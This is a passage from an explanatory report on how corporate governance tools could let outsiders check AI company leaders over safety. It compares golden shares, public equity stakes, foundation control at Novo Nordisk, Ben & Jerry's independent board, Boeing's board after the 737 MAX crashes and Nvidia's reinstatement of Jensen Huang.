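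The contents of the list therefore matter a great deal. In the table's hypothetical example, the chief executive of an AI company has hidden evidence of a danger, and the holder of the golden share has found out.

| Decision that needs the holder's consent | What the holder could do |
|---|---|
| Selling the company or changing its purpose | Nothing about the chief executive |
| Releasing a powerful model | Block the release, but leave him in charge of the next one |
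| Appointing a chief executive | Nothing until he leaves, then reject unsuitable successors |
| Dismissing a chief executive | Only keep him in office |
| Renewing his appointment each year | Refuse, and so end his time in office |

The last row describes an unusual design that none of the four cases uses. The chief executive's job expires on a set date unless the holder of the golden share agrees to renew it, which turns the veto into a power of removal. The holder would not need the support of any directors. But officers of Delaware companies normally stay in office until the board chooses a successor, so a loyal board could keep the chief executive in place by refusing to choose one. The company's founding documents would have to prevent this, probably by naming a successor in advance. The holder would also have to wait for the renewal date, which could be eleven months away.

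Even a golden share that could only veto releases would give an outsider at a company such as Meta, where the founder can replace the whole board, a power like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The holder would still need someone to tell them what was wrong with the model.

### Public stakes in AI developers

Nobody appears to have made a detailed proposal in 2025 or 2026 for a golden share that would let a government or a trust veto an AI developer's unsafe decisions. The proposals that drew attention in 2026 were for part-ownership. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls such a stake a "golden share" and argues that government ownership of important technology companies leads to stagnation and cronyism. Its criticism is about ownership, so only some of it applies to a share that carries a veto but no financial stake.

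Senator Bernie Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal in June 2026. His bill would take half of the stock of AI companies as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund, which would get votes and seats on their boards, according to Fortune (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. At a company where every share has one vote, the fund would come very close to controlling the board, and so to deciding whether the chief executive keeps the job. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the bill also covers data centers and robotics, so it would apply to an enormous number of companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned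 against nationalization.

OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Sam Altman suggested that every leading American developer contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware) values OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion. The talks were at a very early stage in July, and the published terms include no veto or board seat.

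A stake like this could make the government a worse judge of safety. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If holding back a model cut the company's value by a fifth, a 5% stake would lose about $8.5 billion. A true golden share avoids this problem because it pays its holder nothing.

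### Would a government use the veto for safety?

The U.S. Steel case gives reason to doubt that a golden share will be used only for its stated purpose. The government obtained the share in the name of national security, but the matters it protects include the company's name and the location of its head office. According to an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nippon's economic obligations strayed far from traditional security measures. The only known use of the share concerned a plant in Illinois that had stopped making its own steel two years earlier. Local politicians celebrated the decision as a victory for workers, though one can argue that the country needs the plant in case of war.

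The protected matters also include some labor decisions. During the 2026 contract talks between U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers, labor experts thought the protections might help the union, because the company had already promised the government some of what the union would have asked for. But Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president who was not reliably on the union's side, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative contract that November, according to Weiss's *USW says it’s reached a tentative contract agreement with U.S. Steel* (2026).

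Courts would do little to keep a president to the stated purpose. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* explains that the law on foreign takeovers lets the president decide what threatens national security and bars courts from reviewing that finding. The article still supports the golden share, and its best argument is that the arrangement is flexible. An ordinary security agreement sets fixed rules years in advance, while a company can talk the holder of a golden share out of a veto when circumstances change. That flexibility is attractive for AI, which changes quickly, but it also lets a president ask for something unrelated in exchange for consent. The article correctly says that companies have to agree to such shares, but Nippon would have lost a purchase worth nearly $15 billion if it had refused.

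For an AI company, the clause on idling plants is the most worrying precedent. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China could require developers to get its consent before pausing a training run or shutting down a data center. If a developer then found a dangerous flaw and wanted to stop, the president could refuse. A government that could veto the firing of a chief executive could also protect one who was reckless but politically useful. In both cases, the golden share would make the company less safe.

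The American government can already delay the release of AI models without a golden share. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, according to CTV News. A golden share would therefore add little to the government's power over releases, but it would add more to its power over decisions that regulators seldom involve themselves in, such as abolishing a safety committee or moving control of the company to new owners.

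Trustees could hold the veto instead of a government. It could have the same limits that the European court accepted in Belgium: a short list of decisions, a deadline for objecting, written reasons and a right of appeal. A president could not trade such a veto for political favors. But the Reuters trustees gave up their most important principle when the company ran short of money, and an AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power could put its trustees in the same position.

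## The Novo Nordisk Foundation and Ben & Jerry's: guardians of a company's purpose outside AI

In November 2025 the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk replaced the company's chair and six other directors, 24 days after announcing the plan. Two months later the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had no independent directors left, although its owner had agreed in 2000 that it could not remove them. Both the foundation and the independent directors were guardians, who look after a company's purpose from outside the ordinary group of investors. The foundation held most of the votes at Novo Nordisk. The Ben & Jerry's directors could block some uses of the company's name, but the owner chose the chief executive.

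### New leaders at Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's capital through a holding company, Novo Holdings. Most of those shares carry ten times as many votes as the ones the public can buy, so the foundation has 77% of the votes, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. The foundation's aims include giving the company a stable basis for its business and paying for medical research and humanitarian work. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that it can pay for the research and humanitarian work only if Novo Nordisk keeps sending it money.

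In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Its share price had been falling since mid-2024 as its rival Eli Lilly gained ground, and the foundation had discussed a faster succession with the board. Fortune (2025) reported that the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the board as an observer and expected to become a full director the next year. Mike Doustdar, who had run the company's international business, became chief executive that summer.

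The foundation and the board then disagreed about how many directors to change. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep most of its members. The foundation wanted what the board called a "more extensive reconfiguration" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). The board gave way on October 21, when Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the chair, Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for election at a special meeting in November. Only five of the twelve directors stayed: the head of Novo Holdings, Kasim Kutay, and four whom employees had elected, as Danish law allows. On November 14 shareholders elected Sørensen as chair.

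### Why the board gave way

The foundation would have won the vote by 77% to 23% even if every other shareholder had opposed its candidates. The outgoing board said that it had called the meeting after considering the foundation's "control of the majority of votes", so the directors left because they knew they would lose. They presumably had this in mind in May too, when they agreed to part with Jørgensen.

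Having enough votes was only part of why the change went so smoothly. OpenAI's directors also had enough votes in November 2023, but they knew too little about what was happening in the company and had no successor who would support their decision. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, according to BioSpace, and had chaired Novo Holdings since 2018. He could judge the company's problems without relying on Jørgensen's account, and as an observer he had five months to watch the board at work.

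The foundation also had replacements ready. On the day the old board gave way, Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) published the names of its candidates, and Novo Holdings announced that Lars Green would succeed Sørensen as its own chair. One candidate, the drug researcher Mikael Dolsten, withdrew shortly before the vote, but the foundation had enough others to proceed.

The foundation had an easier task than OpenAI's board in one important respect. It was replacing a salaried manager and a group of part-time directors, and no rival was offering to hire Novo Nordisk scientists who left with Lund. A founder with a devoted staff could have caused much more trouble, even for a foundation with 77% of the votes.

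Some investors and the shareholder adviser ISS worried that the foundation was tightening its hold on a company in which other people own most of the capital. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained, as ISS had recommended, and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new directors. Sørensen now chaired both the foundation and the company, so he was overseeing himself. According to BioSpace, he told investors that the foundation did not want to be this involved in the long run, and he planned to stay as chair for only two or three years.

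The investors who complained about the method wanted the same result as the foundation, a more profitable company. A removal over safety would be harder. If Jørgensen had hidden a drug's dangerous side effects, the foundation could have removed him with the same votes, without having to prove anything. But withdrawing the drug would have cost other shareholders a great deal and left the foundation less money for its grants. The Novo Nordisk case is good evidence that a well-prepared majority owner can change a company's leaders quickly, but much weaker evidence that it would do so at its own expense.

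### Other companies that foundations own

Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, so researchers can compare them with companies that have other kinds of owners. A 2018 study of Danish companies by the economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A shake-up like Novo Nordisk's is therefore unusual. Patience probably helps a company that needs ten years to develop a drug, but it is less helpful if the chief executive is the problem. Low turnover among managers could mean either that foundations choose them well or that foundations are slow to admit mistakes.

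Studies have generally found that these companies are about as profitable as others. Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Thomsen tried to explain why some do better than the rest, using data on 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's leaders are from the people who run the company, and found that companies with more distance performed better. Sørensen's double role reduced the distance at Novo Nordisk, and OpenAI has very little, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The correlation doesn't prove that distance improves performance, though, because a company that is doing well may simply need less attention from its foundation.

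Evidence from the United States is less favorable. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey. When its trustees announced in 2002 that they planned to sell, Hershey's shares rose by more than 25% after adjusting for market movements, according to the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff. Some of that rise was the premium any buyer pays for control, but investors also seem to have thought the company would be worth more without the trust.

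These studies measure financial results but not harm to the public, and they mostly concern foundations that want their companies to earn money. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who distinguish such foundations from those that control a company to make it serve a social aim. The OpenAI Foundation is of the second type, and the Danish record provides little evidence about how often such an owner dismisses anyone.

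### An independent board inside Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the business to support causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen nearly half from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to leave the social mission to a board it did not control.

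Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent "Class I" directors, who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. In a court filing, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the company's charitable arm, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel as saying that Unilever could not "run out the clock" on this arrangement.

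However, the directors had only the powers listed in writing. They were responsible for the social mission and the company's donations. *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) quotes a clause that also let them stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority of the board reasonably judged to be at odds with the "Essential Integrity of the Brand". Unilever kept all other powers, including those over finance, operations and the choice of chief executive. It had to consult one or two directors in good faith before appointing a chief executive, but it did not need their consent.

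| | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Ben & Jerry's independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The foundation, with 77% of the votes | The independent directors fill their own seats |
| Who chooses the chief executive | The board that the foundation elects | Unilever, later Magnum |
| Interest in the company's profits | Dividends pay for its grants | None |
| What protects it from removal | Nobody can outvote it | Only fellow independent directors could remove one |

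For about two decades, the directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and, by their account, Unilever kept the plant open. The directors had no power to dismiss the chief executive, but Unilever seems to have preferred a compromise to a public fight.

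### The dispute over sales in occupied territory

In May 2021 the board decided that selling Ben & Jerry's in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand. On July 19 the company announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. His license would end in December 2022. Israeli law bars companies from refusing to serve particular places, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

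The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that sentence over the independent directors' objections. The website's staff worked for him, so the directors had to send their own statement to NBC News.

The decision cost Unilever heavily, though nobody can say exactly how much. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts these sales at almost $1 billion and the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Fried and Reiter put the fall at almost $10 billion over a much shorter period. Neither estimate of the fall separates the effect of the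 dispute from that of the disappointing results Unilever published in the same week. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but many investors had also disliked his failed bid for GSK's consumer health business.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory for as long as he wished. The directors' attempt to end those sales had helped make them permanent. The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting against (Fortune (2022)). They settled that December, and Unilever agreed, among other things, to pay $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever and the board then disagreed over her choices, and in November 2024 the board sued again.

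### First the chief executive, then the directors

In March 2025 Ben & Jerry's told the court that Unilever had removed its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Either way, Ben & Jerry's directors had no vote on his departure and could at most claim a right to be consulted. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years, in protest at Unilever's conduct.

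Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. The new bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had left by late January. The other two had links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum says its changes are consistent with the merger agreement and its normal practice, according to ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

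Instead of dismissing directors, Magnum changed the rules on who could serve, which the ban on removals apparently did not cover. Anyone designing a protected board should protect the eligibility rules too.

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He described their powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments that Unilever allegedly missed.

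Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. The new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may well care about the mission. Cohen said the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

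In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her duties, partly by steering about $350,000 from the charitable foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the counterclaims part of a campaign to intimidate her for supporting Palestinian rights (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and no court has ruled on either side's accusations.

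### Jesse Fried's warning to AI companies

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic should study this history. They argue that guardians can also do too much, although critics usually expect them to do too little because a company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Investors cannot replace guardians after a bad decision, and a company cannot reward them for good ones because benefit to humanity, unlike profit, has no agreed measure. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

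Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. In their reading, the directors dismissed Sam Altman at least partly over safety and endangered the investors' entire stake. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to make OpenAI safer seemed to have made it less safe. He and Reiter do not expect its present directors to try anything similar soon, but they think the danger will grow as new people take over.

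They prefer Anthropic's original design because a large enough majority of shareholders could end the Trust. Trustees who know this, they argue, will avoid unreasonable decisions. Investors would be unlikely to use this "kill switch" when humanity was really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism. (Fried has worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

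In their view, Novo Nordisk and Hershey are not counterexamples to this theory, because the owners of those companies also want profits. The distinction is fair, but it leaves only three companies, and the theory is based on what happened at two of them.

The best reply is that the Ben & Jerry's directors had too little power to achieve their aim. They could announce that sales would end, but they did not control the chief executive, the website or, as it turned out, the rights to the business in Israel. If they had been able to dismiss the chief executive and block the transfer to Zinger, they could have ended the sales, though Unilever's shareholders would have been no happier. Fried and Reiter come close to this point in a footnote suggesting that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. An investors' kill switch would have left the directors with even less power.

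Fried could point out that OpenAI's board had full control on paper and still lost, but it lost to employees and Microsoft, who needed no kill switch to defeat it. The later departures from OpenAI also don't prove that Altman's dismissal made the company less safe. Some of those people might have left anyway, and nobody knows how Altman would have behaved if the board had never challenged him. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

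AI companies also differ from an ice cream company in who is harmed by a guardian's mistake. Investors bear most of the loss if a guardian wrongly stops a sale of ice cream, but the public may be harmed if a guardian wrongly lets a dangerous AI model go ahead. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could pose a major threat to humanity, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. Their advice is mainly for people deciding whether to buy the shares.

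Their confidence in the kill switch depends on shareholders recognizing a real danger. OpenAI's employees understood the technology far better than most shareholders do, yet they sided with Altman without seeing the board's evidence. The paper also appeared in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing gave the founders most of the general vote and left other investors little chance of ending the Trust against the founders' wishes.

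Fried and Reiter raise a further problem with guarding a single company. If guardians at one AI developer stop a profitable project, a competitor without guardians can take it up, perhaps with the same engineers. This is a serious objection to using guardians to slow AI development in general, but a weaker one to dismissing a chief executive who hides test results, because honest reports from a leading laboratory are just as useful when a competitor is reckless.

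The hardest part of their argument to answer is that a board can change over time. In 2000 Unilever made its promise to directors it already knew, who had served quietly on the old board. Those directors and their successors chose the next ones, and twenty years later the board was fighting over a cause that was not in the merger agreement. Mittal and her colleagues saw it as part of the company's social mission, while Fried and Reiter think it was outside the mission that Unilever had agreed to protect. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors in much the same way. Someone outside the group should probably be able to step in if later trustees stray from the company's purpose. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can do this for the Foundation, and neither loses money when a model is delayed.

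## Boeing and Nvidia: boards without a special safety mechanism

At most large companies, no trust or foundation guards a public purpose and no founder holds a majority of the votes. Boeing, the aircraft maker, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, are two examples. Boeing's directors dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, 14 months after the first of two crashes that killed 346 people. Nvidia's directors accepted Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026 over his personal conduct, not over safety, and took him back 11 days later.

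### Two crashes and fourteen months

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In March 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed another 157 people.

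Boeing's shareholders used their right to inspect the company's records and then sued the directors. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery described what the records showed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). No director had yet testified, and because she was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, she had to assume the shareholders' account was true. But much of that account came from Boeing's own minutes and emails.

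No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The full board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no standing instruction to report on it. Directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it, and the news was mostly favorable.

Muilenburg was both chairman and chief executive, and after the first crash the directors got much of their information from him. He assured them that the plane was safe. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, he told them the story was false. The directors first discussed the crash as a group more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional call. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they considered an investigation of their own but decided to wait for the regulators to finish theirs.

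| Date | Days since the first crash | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | 0 | Lion Air crash |
| March 10, 2019 | 132 | Ethiopian Airlines crash |
| March 13, 2019 | 135 | US regulators ground the 737 MAX |
| October 11, 2019 | 347 | The board makes David Calhoun chair; Muilenburg stays as chief executive |
| November 5, 2019 | 372 | Calhoun says on television that Muilenburg "has done everything right" |
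| December 23, 2019 | 420 | Boeing announces Muilenburg's departure |

Ignorance was a major reason the board did not act before the second crash, but better information might not have been enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, estimated in late 2018 that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software.

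After March 2019 the directors could hardly claim they didn't know about the safety problem, since two new planes had crashed within five months and regulators around the world had grounded the rest. The board set up a safety committee that year. But Calhoun, then the lead independent director, told newspapers that the board had responded quickly to the first crash and had considered whether to ground the plane. Zurn thought the records supported an inference that this was untrue. She counted the interviews against the directors because Calhoun's statements suggested he knew what the board should have done.

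The directors had some reasons to be patient. Muilenburg was an engineer who had spent his career at Boeing, work on the MAX had begun before he took charge, and a new chief executive would have needed months to learn what he already knew. They lost patience when the commercial damage became severe. In December 2019 the head of the FAA rebuked Boeing for pushing an unrealistic schedule for the plane's return, and Boeing announced that it would stop making the MAX. Muilenburg lost his job a week later. Boeing said it needed to restore confidence among regulators, customers and others. He left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits, but no severance pay.

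Boeing's board removed Muilenburg over safety, but only after both crashes. Nothing in the company's charter prevented it from acting sooner. A majority of the directors could have dismissed him at any time in the 420 days between the first crash and his removal.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware's courts expect directors to find out about serious risks, a duty known as Caremark after a 1996 case about a health-care company of that name. Under the test that the state's Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore the warnings they receive through it. Carelessness alone is not a breach, and William Allen, the judge in the original case, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff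 to win on.

Suing directors for poor oversight became somewhat easier in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Contaminated products from Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had killed three people. The court let shareholders sue because Blue Bell's board had no committee and no regular reports on food safety, the risk that mattered most to the business. Managers followed food-safety rules and dealt with inspectors, but that did not show that the board was overseeing food safety.

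Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing and allowed both kinds of claim to proceed. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and then ignored the warning from that crash, treating it mainly as a legal and public relations problem. Boeing's dealings with the FAA did not excuse the directors. Her ruling meant that they faced a substantial risk of liability, but she did not find them liable.

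The directors settled in November 2021, before trial and without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to seek compensation separately. Boeing also agreed to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, to have at least three directors with experience in safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson so that employees who did certification work for the FAA could raise concerns with someone other than their own managers.

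The Caremark duty makes directors more likely to learn of a danger, but it does much less to make them act on it. A board that sets up a committee, reads its reports in good faith and keeps a reckless chief executive anyway faces little risk from a Caremark suit. Courts also enforce the duty after the harm has occurred, and they do not replace the chief executive. In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended a version of the duty to officers in a case about McDonald's, so a head of safety who knows of a serious danger may be legally obliged to report it to superiors.

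The same reasoning probably applies to AI developers that are Delaware corporations, because the safety of their models is as central to their business as the safety of planes is to Boeing's. A board that received no regular reports on what the company's models could do would closely resemble Boeing's board in 2018. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, the kind of body that Boeing lacked.

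On January 5, 2024, with Boeing's new arrangements in place, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 minutes after takeoff. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. On March 25, Calhoun, who had succeeded Muilenburg as chief executive, announced that he would leave by the end of the year. The chair also gave up his seat. Kelly Ortberg, who came from outside the company, became chief executive that August.

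Calhoun said leaving was his own decision. Still, Boeing changed its leaders much faster than it had in 2019, and after a far less deadly accident. The new safety committee may have helped, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the heads of several airlines had also asked to meet the directors without Calhoun. Pressure from these customers, who had waited years for their planes, probably influenced the directors more than the committee's reports did.

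### Jensen Huang's resignation

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it ever since. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, he could not replace directors who turned against him, because he owns only a few percent of the company and has no shares with extra votes.

On November 8, 2026, Nvidia announced that its board was opening an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The same day, in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, he apologized to employees for being unfaithful to his wife. The independent directors then hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, to lead the investigation. On November 12, Huang resigned as chief executive and director. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and Harvey Jones the first chair of its board.

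Jones told investors on November 17 that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing personal behavior that broke the company's code of conduct, according to Lichtenberg's *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (2026). The reported behavior included relationships with two employees and with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says in a photo caption that he was "removed". The directors have not said whether they would have dismissed him if he had refused to resign.

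The more serious allegations concern national security. US intelligence agencies suspect Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, of working for China. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed helped move Nvidia's most advanced technology to China. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether Nvidia had misled investors.

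China denies that it ran an espionage operation against Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026). Megaspeed has promised to cooperate with the government. None of the investigations had published a finding by early December.

### Six days from refusal to reinstatement

At first the board seemed determined to replace Huang. On the November 17 call, Jones said that it "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" and had hired a search firm. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi put Huang's chances of getting the job at 9%. The board also created a dedicated committee on national security and export controls that day, though like Boeing's board, it did so only after the trouble had begun. Nvidia said its staff in those areas would report directly to the committee as well as to Kress.

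Six days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia announced that the board had met with him several times and was now satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". It added that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no risk to national security. It also argued that his return was best for shareholders, employees, partners and customers. Kim's investigation was still under way, so the board judged Huang's candor before its own lawyers had finished checking what he said.

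President Donald Trump had publicly campaigned for Huang's return. Mollman, in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, traces how his support grew. On November 16 Trump said that he "would not mind" Huang's return. By Friday, November 20, he wanted Huang to apologize and return, and on Sunday he urged the board to rehire Huang. The board reportedly met late that night. Afterward Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors, adding, "And I convinced them." A White House spokesman called Trump "totally involved" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*).

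The extent of Trump's involvement is less certain. Semafor reported, citing an unnamed source, that Trump had phoned into the board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump told CNBC only that he was "represented" there. The company has acknowledged the government's input on national security, which is narrower than Trump's claim that he persuaded the board. The directors did not comment when the Associated Press asked.

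Investors were pressing for the same result. Nvidia's shares fell sharply in the week after Jones ruled out a return, and they rose about 34% on the day Huang came back. The company had been worth roughly $3.8 trillion on November 17, so the gain probably came to around a trillion dollars. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who thought the board "had no choice". Elon Musk and many technology founders had lobbied for Huang too. The startup investor Paul Graham wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, except the directors, who were "not in tech". (Jones used to run Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips.)

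Pressure from the president and from the share price built up over the same few days, so the timing does not show which mattered more. The two also affected each other. Trump said the market's fall had "probably" influenced him, but that he cared more about the long term. He owned Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, which the White House says outside advisers manage without his direction.

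Employees seem to have played a smaller part at Nvidia than at OpenAI, where nearly all the staff threatened to leave before Sam Altman was reinstated. Kress described opinions among Nvidia's staff as "diverse" and said business was continuing as usual. The company had just reported record sales and raised no concerns about its finances. It could have survived a few more months of searching for a successor, though its shareholders would have hated the delay.

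### Did the board do its job?

Many critics fault Nvidia's board for reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO. In *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University said shareholders should demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College argued that Huang had now seen he could do anything he wanted and get away with it. Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor, said directors stop being independent after about eight years. Five of Nvidia's ten directors had served longer than that, three of them since 1993.

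The directors have a better defense than this criticism suggests. Nvidia is an ordinary company whose board is supposed to serve the shareholders, and they made their wishes unusually clear. The directors also had good reason to ask the government for help, because a private law firm cannot easily find out what American intelligence agencies know about a suspected spy. Some safeguards remained in place after Huang returned. Jones stayed as chair, and a new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee instead of to Huang.

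But the government was a poor source of reassurance, because the president was lobbying for one answer while his departments were still investigating. Nvidia also needs the government's permission to export its most advanced chips to some countries, which gave its directors a strong reason not to quarrel with him. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this way of governing "Presidentialism". According to the Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026), it is most evident when a powerful chief executive can use a bond with Trump as protection from the board.

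Trump helped bring about the reversal without a golden share, a board seat or a significant number of votes, so the episode also matters for companies with more elaborate protections. Even a trust that stops investors from voting out directors who dismiss a chief executive cannot stop a president from phoning those directors. However, Nvidia's case is weak evidence of what would happen after a dismissal over safety, because investors and founders could forgive an affair more readily than a hidden danger, and Huang's defenders could treat the spying allegations as unproven.

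On December 3, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators from both parties asked about smuggled chips, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China through smuggling, NPR reports. Some lawmakers accused him of lying about sales there, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) sums up the testimony with the words "I made statements that were truthful."

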